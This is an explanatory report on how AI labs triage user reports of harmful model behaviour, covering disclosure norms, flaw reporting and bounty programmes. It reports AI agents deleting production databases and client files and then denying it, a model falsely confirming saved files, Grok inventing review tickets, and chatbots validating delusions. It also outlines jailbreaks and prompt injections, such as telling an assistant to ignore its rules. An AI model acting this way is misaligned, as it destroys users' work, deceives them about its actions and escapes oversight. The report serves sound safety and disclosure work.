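# How AI labs should receive and triage users' reports of harmful model behaviour

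## What a behavioural harm report is and who sends one

A behavioural harm report is a message from a user telling an AI company that its model said or did something harmful. These companies, known as labs, include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google (maker of Gemini). Their products run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to write replies. Some products are agents, which can also edit files, run commands or send email on the user's behalf. Labs test their models before release, but they can't test them with every language, state of mind and computer that users will have. Many problems are discovered only when someone outside the lab notices and reports them.

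These messages vary widely in quality. Some senders attach an exact transcript, while others pass on a rumour, mistake an ordinary error for malice, or paste in pages of machine-written text in the hope of a reward. The lab has to find the real failures among them with limited staff.

### Terms

The vocabulary comes partly from safety engineering and partly from computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing reporting forms and designs a shared one, uses *flaw* as the broadest term. It means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An *incident* is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *vulnerability* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and security professionals use the word for weaknesses that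 an attacker could exploit. For example, a chatbot that will insult a minority when asked a certain question has a flaw from its release, and the incident happens when a user reads the insult.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic notes in a proposal for grading jailbreaks that some unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful output. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form reserved for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats.

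*Triage* means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and urgency, and sending each to someone who can act on it.

### Behaviour, code, accounts and other users

A behavioural harm report concerns what the model itself wrote or did. A fault in the lab's code or servers, such as a bug that shows one customer's data to another, is a matter for the security team. OpenAI restricts its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities to technical weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data, and directs jailbreaks and hallucinations (facts that the model invents) to other channels. Anthropic's vulnerability programme similarly excludes the content of prompts and responses, and gives a separate mailbox for safety issues and jailbreaks.

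Complaints about accounts concern identity and permissions, and they can be sorted further. OpenAI runs two bounty programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports. Its safety bounty covers ways of evading a ban, while its security bounty covers access to data or features beyond a user's permissions. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* distinguishes problematic material that another user has shared publicly from material that the sender received in a Claude output, and only a complaint about the second kind is a report about behaviour.

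When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it gave a reason for the split between code and behaviour. It wrote on the programme's page that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted by TechTarget at the time). Programmers can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but nobody can trace a language model's insult to a particular line.

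The boundary is less clear with agents. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider was Railway. The founder could reasonably have complained to Anthropic about the model's decision, to Cursor's maker about the tool's permissions, or to Railway about the lack of a safeguard. To handle some confusion of this sort, OpenAI's safety and security teams triage submissions together and may move a report from one bounty to the other, as SecurityWeek reported.

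### Four sample reports

Four invented reports give an idea of the range.

A woman writes to an AI lab about her brother. For four months he has spent most nights talking to its chatbot, and he now believes that it is conscious and has chosen him to publish a new theory of physics. She knows that he has stopped going to work and no longer answers his friends. Her evidence is two photographs of his screen, one of which shows the chatbot calling the theory a breakthrough. She does not know what he typed, which version of the model he used, or what the several thousand other messages contain, and she cannot log in to his account. She wants the lab to make this stop and to reply this week.

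A freelance developer asked a coding agent to tidy a project folder. The agent deleted a directory of client files and, when the developer asked, said it had removed nothing. The developer has the full log of commands, with times and version numbers, and wants the files back, money for the lost days and a fix. The log proves that this happened once, but it doesn't show how often the agent would do it again, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. Real users have posted very similar stories. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) includes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the user lost the data.

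A nurse in Romania asked a chatbot, in Romanian, how to explain a vaccination schedule to a Roma family. The answer contained a demeaning remark about Roma parents. When she asked the same question in English, she got an ordinary reply. Her evidence is one screenshot and this one comparison. She wants the lab to correct the fault and isn't seeking payment or a long correspondence. The screenshot shows the lab's reviewer that the remark appeared once, if the reviewer trusts it and can read Romanian.

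A professional tester has written a prompt that got a model to answer 43 of 50 requests it should have refused. The report contains the prompt, all 50 transcripts and the model's version number, so the lab can check the claim by running the prompt itself. The tester knows more about this failure than the lab does, and wants payment, public credit and a promise that the lab will not ban their account for testing. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed yet.

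Among these four, the strength of the proof has little to do with the amount of harm. The tester can prove nearly everything but has no victim to report, while the sister describes a man losing his job and his friends with almost no proof. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a public link to a conversation on the chatbot's own site is better proof than a screenshot because nobody can doctor it. But screenshots can capture the work of agents, which happens outside chat windows, and the people who post them tend to explain what went wrong.

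### What users complain about

Labs' inboxes are largely private, so the broadest evidence on users' complaints comes from public forums. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied Reddit discussions of seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They searched 51 communities from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2025, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify each risk a user described and assign it to one of seven categories from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The model chose the same category as the researchers 87% of the time on 200 entries they had also coded by hand.

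Of the complaints, 58.4% were about reliability, such as invented sources, inconsistent answers and misunderstood tasks. Another 16.4% concerned accountability and transparency, such as confusing prices and unexplained limits, and 9.3% concerned security and resilience, which includes both jailbreaks and outages. Safety accounted for 6.4%, fairness for 4.5%, privacy for 3.9% and explainability for 1.2%. The sister's report would fall under safety and the nurse's under fairness, which together make up about 11% of complaints. That figure is only a rough guide, because the developer's deleted files could go under reliability or safety. Still, a lab with a single "feedback" box should probably expect most submissions to be about something other than harm.

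The mix of complaints differed by chatbot. Li and colleagues compared the number of complaints in each category with the number they would expect if every chatbot had the same profile. They expressed the gap as a residual, where anything beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. ChatGPT had many more safety complaints than expected (9.7) and more fairness complaints (4.0). Claude had more complaints about security and resilience (7.8), largely because users complained of outages and instability. Gemini had more about privacy (3.7), and DeepSeek had more about both security (11.1) and privacy (5.3). The residuals do not rank the chatbots by danger. Reddit under-represents older people and non-English speakers, so this method would tend to miss complaints like the nurse's, which was in Romanian. Reddit's search interface also returned only top-ranked posts, and people may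 use different chatbots for different things.

In some of the posts, users of Gemini, Claude and Mistral described sending feedback and support emails that nobody answered. Inadequate feedback channels made up 0.37% of all the complaints, or roughly 120 mentions, which is too few to estimate how often labs fail to reply. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, a few participants had also tried to report harm to the platforms and were deflected, blamed or ignored. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 products and found that they were often hard to find.

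A user may even believe that a report has been sent when it has not. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a user had proposed edits to the online encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. Over several months, xAI's chatbot, Grok, told the user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that would respond in 48 to 72 hours, all of which it had made up.

Going public can work better than writing to the company. When an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, the story spread on X, and the chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then separated development databases from production ones, improved its system for undoing changes, and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. One case doesn't establish a rule, but it gives people who have seen it a reason to post publicly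 before writing to the company, or instead of writing to it.

### What relatives see and what users see

The sister's report has a close real counterpart. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, after the group had removed identifying details. The researchers kept 185 of the 237 responses and dropped those that were empty, duplicated or too short on detail to use. They dropped 42 of the 137 responses from users themselves but only 10 of the 100 from relatives, partners and friends, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts.

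A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme, in 46.1% of the delusional cases, was that the AI was conscious. Of all the accounts, 56.8% mentioned social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship, 21.1% a hospital admission and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. About two thirds of the accounts involved ChatGPT, which may only reflect how many people use it.

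The two groups of senders noticed different things:

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight into one's own condition | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives describe consequences, while users are better placed to describe the conversation. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, since the project asked relatives outright whether the person had isolated themselves. Relatives may also write only about the worse cases. Morrin and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a person in the middle of a delusion often cannot recognise it as one and so has nothing to report. If that is right, a lab that hears only from account holders will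 hear little about this kind of harm while it is happening.

The project asked relatives thirteen questions about the person's age and country, the platform, changes in behaviour, the type of harm and when it happened. It did not ask for the model version, a transcript or anything else the chatbot had written. These questions are reasonable for a support group, but a lab could not investigate much with the answers.

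We can't tell from these accounts how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Everyone in the sample had sought out a site for people harmed by AI, nobody checked the diagnoses, and nearly a third reported an earlier mental illness. Trained raters agreed on whether an account described a delusion only 70.8% of the time before a third rater settled disputes. The head of the Human Line Project also co-wrote the paper. Morrin and colleagues call the findings preliminary signal detection, and they seem good enough for that purpose, since 102 descriptions of a similar pattern are a reason to investigate the model.

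### From a rare failure to a daily number

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If those shares held for 1.2 billion users, they would amount to 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. The percentages don't measure how often the model answered badly, but they show how many people a rare bad answer could reach.

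The number of reports to expect from a given failure follows from simple arithmetic:

reports per day = weekly users × share who meet the failure in a week × share of those who report it ÷ 7

Suppose that, among 1.2 billion users, one in 100,000 meets a certain harmful behaviour each week. If 1% of those 12,000 people report it, the lab receives 120 reports a week, or about 17 a day. Both rates are assumptions, and the number of reports depends heavily on them. If a rarer failure reaches one user in ten million, or 120 people a week, and only one in a thousand of them reports it, the lab receives a report roughly once every eight weeks.

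The report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. The ratio will differ between users. Testers who hope for payment report nearly everything they find, while a man who believes the chatbot has chosen him reports nothing.

If one user in 100,000 sends a mistaken, irrelevant or machine-written report each week, the lab will receive about 1,700 of these a day on top of the 17 real ones. At five minutes each, reading them all would occupy 18 people for eight hours every day, and only about one report in 100 would be real. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a similarly low proportion on X. They used a cheap language model to search 3.39 million posts for reports of AI systems deceiving or defying their users. It picked out 183,420 possible reports, of which a stronger model judged only 895 credible, about one in 200. These described 698 separate incidents.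 Posts on X are not submissions to a lab, and many of the rejected ones may have described real faults of other kinds, but a lab that accepts reports from the public should plan for a roughly similar proportion.

An intake system can therefore fail by missing a real failure or by wearing out the people who run it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for learning about AI systems from many users' reports together, acknowledges the related dangers that reports may be too noisy or biased to use and that some users may never report at all. Preventing one failure can easily cause the other. For example, a lab could sharply reduce its staff's reading by discarding every report without a transcript or a log. That rule would keep the developer's and the tester's reports but discard the sister's, which is the only one of the four about a person who is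 in danger while the report waits.

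## How security vulnerability disclosure works and what carries over to model behaviour

Software companies have taken reports of security faults from strangers for about thirty years, and AI labs already follow the resulting practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for faults in their own code. The person who finds a fault tells the company privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. The standard manual is *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). Two international standards cover the company's side of the work: ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between.

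### From private report to public advisory

The finder discovers the weakness, and the vendor makes the product. Sometimes a coordinator steps in because the finder can't reach the vendor, or because many vendors have the same weakness and need to fix it together. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is a long-established coordinator.

On 23 July 2026 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, reported one in Microsoft Windows. The dates come from *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public list of its reports. Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed technical description, and a well-run vendor first acknowledges it. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports about its own systems within three business days, and Anthropic (2026) promised the same in the vulnerability policy it used until May. The vendor's engineers then check that the weakness is real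 and assess how much damage it could do. Microsoft released a fix on 11 August, 19 days after the report. Project Zero normally gives users another 30 days to install a fix before it publishes the details, which would put publication at about 10 September.

A confirmed vulnerability often gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that the finder, the vendor and affected customers know they are discussing the same one. The American non-profit MITRE manages the programme, which authorises other organisations to assign numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each of these organisations describes which vulnerabilities it will number. OpenAI is one of them, and it generally numbers vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not those on its own servers. ChatGPT's models run on those servers, so most harmful replies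 would not get a number even if OpenAI counted behaviour as a vulnerability.

The last step is to publish an advisory so that customers know what to do. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the CVE record for a prompt injection weakness in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that a language model will read. The record lists the affected versions, so a customer running 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 no longer has the problem. It also gives the type of weakness and credits the finder, who reported it through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others. The finder's full description of the attack is still behind a login.

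### Deadlines

Vendors once decided when a finder could publish. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers worked that way for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix, and the details become public if the vendor misses that deadline. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the weakness, the limit drops to 7 days.

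Project Zero's 90-day deadlines seem to work. By July 2025 the team had set them for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of those without a fix, so vendors had met the deadline or its extension 95.5% of the time. One vendor's responses became 40% faster. These are Project Zero's own figures, and a small company might ignore a less famous finder. The team also applies the deadlines to its own employer, Google. On 3 November 2026, five of the six overdue reports on its list concerned Google's Android and Pixel products.

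Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week. The notice includes the vendor, product, date and deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025).

Project Zero has a separate rule for vendors that call a report invalid or refuse to fix the vulnerability. The team publishes the details straight away, marks the case "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It believes vendors now examine its reports more carefully as a result. For model behaviour, this rule could matter more than the 90-day disclosure deadline, because a lab will often reply that the reported behaviour was acceptable.

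A disclosure deadline has already worked for at least one flaw in a language model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recounts how researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output passages from its training data in 2023, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. The case was well suited to a deadline because the researchers were professionals with a repeatable attack.

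### Safe harbour

A finder who probes a company's systems may break its terms of service or even the law. Many vendors therefore offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. In its policy, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against researchers who followed its guidelines. They had to avoid damaging systems or keeping other people's data, and they could not demand money by threatening to publish. Anthropic alone would decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

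This promise would have done little for the professional tester among the four sample reports, who got a model to answer 43 of 50 forbidden requests. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, and its safe harbour clause covered lawsuits but not account bans. A ban is probably more likely than a lawsuit, since 50 forbidden requests from a tester look much like 50 from someone who wants the answers. HackerOne lists AI safe harbour separately from ordinary safe harbour, and Anthropic's programme had a positive entry for ordinary safe harbour but a blank one for AI safe harbour. To protect the tester, the promise would have to explicitly permit testing of model behaviour and cover account bans as well as lawsuits.

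### Five assumptions about the fault

The steps from report to advisory rest on five assumptions: the fault is discrete, it can be reproduced on demand, someone can say what the correct behaviour is, a patch will remove the fault, and keeping it secret until then protects people. These are reasonable assumptions for a vulnerability in Windows.

Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain why faults in learned models are less discrete than faults in code. Everyone expects the filter to miss some emails, so a report about one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of them may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. The tester has found something similar. The developer whose agent deleted client files has isolated one bad command but not its cause, and the nurse has one demeaning remark that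 may or may not belong to a pattern. The sister is complaining about four months of encouragement, in which perhaps no single message was at fault. Cattell and colleagues add that some outputs are unacceptable even once. A lab therefore can't dismiss every isolated report as ordinary error.

An engineer with the right version of Windows can usually reproduce a weakness by following the finder's steps. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its maker can change the model without users noticing, after which nobody outside the lab can reproduce the old behaviour. The lab can still check the tester's report by running the same 50 requests and seeing whether it gets about 43 answers. It is still unknown whether the behaviour the nurse and the developer reported can be reproduced. The lab could easily ask the model the nurse's question several hundred times in Romanian,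 but it would have to rebuild the developer's folder before testing that report. The brother's four months of conversations can't be rerun from two photographs.

Security also has a settled idea of what counts as a flaw. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Harmful model behaviour has no equally short definition. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's system for moderating posts, which follows very intricate rules. An outsider may report an example that looks damning but turns out to be an understandable mistake, and the company may reject a valid complaint by citing statistics that no outsider can check.

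Most of the sample reports are easier to judge than that. An agent shouldn't delete client files and then deny it, and an answer about vaccines shouldn't insult Roma parents. The lab's own usage rules should settle which of the tester's requests the model had to refuse. The sister's case is harder. The chatbot was wrong to call the theory a breakthrough, but it is much less clear when in the four months it should have changed course, or what it should have said instead.

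A patch for Windows replaces the faulty code on every machine that installs it. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that people do not always agree on what "fixing" a vulnerability in AI would mean. The lab may have to retrain the model or redefine what it is for, and the problem can return in a later version. Unlike a Windows patch, though, a change on the lab's own servers reaches everyone without an installation. A lab could quickly block the tester's exact prompt, but a reworded one might still work. The maker of the coding tool could require permission before any deletion, which would protect the next developer's files but wouldn't stop the agent from giving a false account of what it had done. In the cases of the nurse and the sister, the lab can probably only make the behaviour less common.

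The case for secrecy is that attackers could learn about an unfixed weakness from its publication. Project Zero sets deadlines partly because attackers often find the same weaknesses on their own, and AI has made this more common. On a security mailing list that Openwall (2026) archives, Clemens Lang described independent groups using language models and reporting the same issue during the embargo, the period of agreed secrecy. Jacob Bachmeyer argued there that people should treat any weakness found with a language model as already public. Stanley (2026), a coordinator for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports they were trying to handle in private.

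Some secrecy still makes sense for the tester's jailbreak, because anyone could copy a working prompt. The other three reports involve no attacker. Developers who knew that the agent sometimes deletes files could make backups. Cattell and colleagues similarly argue that members of a group affected by bias need to know about it so they can change how they use the model. Keeping the sister's report quiet until the lab had a fix would leave other families without a warning.

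| Assumption | Sister | Developer | Nurse | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is discrete | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| It repeats on demand | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Someone can say what correct behaviour is | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patch removes it | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Secrecy before the patch protects people | No | No | No | Mostly |

A lab that put all four reports through its security process would serve the tester fairly well, but it would probably close the sister's report at the validation step because she has nothing an engineer could run.

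### Coordinated flaw disclosure

The assumption about correct behaviour carries over best, and the alternative that Cattell and colleagues propose, coordinated flaw disclosure, depends on it. The CVE programme applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, but they would judge each AI system against its vendor's own description of it. They use "flaw" fairly narrowly, to mean unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the vendor has defined.

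The vendor would publish these in an extended model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. Under intent, the vendor states what the system is for and how well it should perform. The examples include an image generator whose maker promises pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias, and a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001. Under scope, the vendor lists known problems that it can't or won't solve in the next year, so that nobody needs to report them.

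A report would consist of at least one input, the output the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how the output contradicts the card. The vendor first checks that the samples match the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report if the samples are too few or one-sided.

The largest change from security practice is that a sender who disagrees with the lab's decision can appeal to an independent panel. In security, the usual recourse for a finder whose report the vendor rejects is to go public. The panel could also ask for data that the lab will not publish. For example, if the lab tells the nurse that one screenshot proves nothing, the panel could ask how often the model makes such remarks about Roma people in Romanian and settle the dispute without releasing the lab's records.

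After accepting a flaw, the vendor adds the samples to its own tests and reruns them at intervals. This suits model behaviour better than a single patch, because it would catch a problem that came back in a later version.

People use general-purpose chatbots for many things that no model card mentions. Cattell and colleagues therefore add a "common use" clause that brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the vendor never intended it. Long personal conversations like the brother's would presumably qualify at any large lab.

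The proposal would help the nurse most and the sister least. The sister's photographs show one bad output but not what her brother had typed, so she could not complete the basic form. The proposal also has no faster route for a person in danger.

The vendor writes the card, so it also has an incentive to protect itself by promising little. One sample exclusion in the proposal describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. If a company wrote its whole card this way, users would have almost nothing to appeal to. The common use clause limits this, but Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard for what a card must contain.

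They expect the panel to have little work because vendors and finders settle most security cases between themselves. That may not hold for a public inbox. The earlier estimate for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users was about 1,700 mistaken or irrelevant reports a day. If one in a hundred of those senders appealed, the panel would receive 17 groundless cases a day.

Cattell and colleagues planned a first trial for DEF CON 32, a hacker convention in August 2024. Participants would receive a model card and write statistically valid reports, vendors would respond, and independent experts would settle disputes. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement in which a neutral body would give each confirmed safety hazard a number, much as the CVE programme does for vulnerabilities.

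### Should security's institutions take on behaviour?

So far the CVE programme has mostly kept to software. Its AI working group drafted a playbook on when weaknesses in AI products should get CVE numbers, which the CVE Board (2025) discussed that October. The group thought most issues arise in the applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves. Prompt injection gets CVE numbers as a weakness in applications, and by November 2026 CIRCL listed 29 CVE records for it. In one, a user could get a product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules.

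Flaws in models themselves have been handled less consistently. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that let outsiders build a copy of its model. That weakness received a CVE number, but a method of getting malware past Cylance's detector received only a public note from CERT/CC.

More recently, the CVE Program has focused on AI as a tool for finding bugs. More than 700 people registered for its online forum in July 2026, where participants discussed duplicates, false positives and overworked maintainers. The CVE Program (2026) recorded no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that discover vulnerabilities, so it would not help someone with a complaint about a chatbot's replies.

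CERT/CC's parent institute decided in 2023 that the field needed a response team for AI security incidents, and set one up (*Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2024). CERT/CC can now receive reports from FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues designed. Staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

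Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, makes the case for a coordinator in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Someone who spots a problem in one model will not usually check whether other vendors' products share it. A coordinator can check, then issue CVE numbers and public notes to alert everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues report that a person who discovers a shared flaw currently has to report it separately to each company. A coordinator would save testers a good deal of time, since a prompt that works on one lab's model may well work on others.

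NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many AI models run on, opposes giving CVE numbers to models. It argues on its developer site that the numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and should be reserved for the software around models. Attackers can extract data from, or feed misleading inputs to, any model they can use without restriction, so in NVIDIA's view, recording this for one model adds no new information.

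NVIDIA's argument is about deliberate attacks, but it is even stronger for reports that involve no attacker. Most reports are of this kind, since security and resilience made up less than a tenth of the Reddit complaints that Li and colleagues classified. Even *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, an early working paper in favour of extending security policy to AI, focused mainly on intentional attacks.

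In practice, many companies already take the narrower view. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 45% of vendors accept reports of harmful outputs, 27% accept reports of jailbreaks and 17% accept reports of hallucinations. It also found that 44% of vendors did not mention AI in their policies.

The critics seem to be right about identifiers. A CVE number is useful because a GitLab customer can use it to find out which version to install, whereas a chatbot user often can't choose the version and has nothing to install. The case for a coordinator is stronger because it doesn't depend on there being an attacker. If several labs trained their models on the same Romanian web pages, several chatbots might make the same remark about Roma parents, and the nurse is unlikely to test them all.

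Deadlines could carry over with some changes. A lab often can't promise to remove a behaviour within 90 days, but it can promise to say by then whether it regards the behaviour as a flaw and what it has changed. If the lab declines to act, the sender could publish the report together with the lab's reasons, as Project Zero does. This would all be too slow for the sister, who wants a reply this week. Even the 7 days Project Zero allows when attackers are already using a weakness would be slow for a man who spends most nights talking to the chatbot.

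## What model behaviour bounty programmes pay for

Some AI companies have extended bug bounties from their code to the behaviour of their models. Each programme has a published scope, which lists the kinds of problem it will pay for.

### The programmes compared

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. It mainly covers agents that do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private programmes, including one on biology. In July OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

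Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks. It offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) and up to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2026 Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking that it should refuse.

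Google and Microsoft pay for reports of security faults in their AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the scheme Google launched in October 2025, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives some of its results. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* sets out the terms for the company's chatbot.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes that paid for reports of bias, all of them American. Twitter (2021) ran the first, on an image-cropping tool, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence began a series in 2024.

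| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Proof required | Reward | Who can enter | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of bans | Jailbreaks, rude or easily found content | For hijacking, success at least 50% of the time | From $250 | Anyone | Six rewards by mid-2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Everything else | One prompt that defeats a fixed set of questions | Up to $50,000 | Approved applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Confidential |
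| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction | Narrower jailbreaks | Detailed answers to a fixed set of questions | Up to $35,000 | Approved applicants | None found in the first programme, one in a public challenge |
| Anthropic, cyber | Ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Tricks that reveal the model's instructions | A technique that Anthropic can assess | None named at launch | Security researchers | New in 2026 |
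| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' data and accounts, theft of models | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | An attack that affects security | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone | $350,000 paid in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security weaknesses | Harmful or false content | Steps that work on the latest version, with a conversation ID | $250 to $30,000 | Anyone | No figures in the terms |
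| Twitter, bias (2021) | Harms from image cropping | Other products | A written case, with code and data | $7,000 in total | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Biases over age, weight, disability and script |
| Humane Intelligence, first challenge (2024) | Prompts, data and software for finding bad outputs | Problems outside three set categories | For beginners, prompts that produce violations | About $10,000 in total | Anyone | Test prompts, data and predictive models |

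### Hijacked agents and the 50% rule

OpenAI pays for a report of a prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Such an attack might be text hidden on a web page that makes an agent send the user's documents to the attacker.

The figure applies only to hijacking. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm". The programme's detailed rules, quoted in the forum essay, also allow reports of less reliable attacks with serious results, if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a "one-off fluke".

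The essay still calls 50% "far too high of a burden" because terrorists, for example, would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That is a good reason to take unreliable jailbreaks seriously, but OpenAI handles those in its biology bounty, which has a different test.

A better objection is that the threshold measures how easily OpenAI can check a report, which has little to do with how much harm the fault does. An attacker who shows the same hidden text to 10,000 agents and succeeds 5% of the time has 500 victims. Accidents can be rarer and still affect more people. If a million people a week asked an agent to tidy a folder, and it deleted their files in one of every thousand jobs, a thousand people would lose files each week.

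So far OpenAI has paid for very few safety reports. A few days after the launch, DIGIT, a technology news site, counted two rewards, averaging $500. The forum essay later counted six and put the recent average at $250, the minimum. By March 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 reports over about three years. The essay gives the fairly robust state of OpenAI's systems as the most likely explanation for the low number. Too few people may also know about the programme, or OpenAI may be judging reports strictly. OpenAI doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

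### Universal jailbreaks

Bounties for universal jailbreaks pay for a single method that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list of dangerous questions written by the lab. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), one prompt had to get the model to answer ten questions from a fresh chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and restricted testing to the desktop version of its coding tool, Codex. Participants must keep their prompts, findings and correspondence with OpenAI secret, so the public can't tell whether anyone has won.

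Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty to test classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. However, the filters refused too many harmless requests and were expensive to run, so Anthropic rebuilt them before offering a public challenge.

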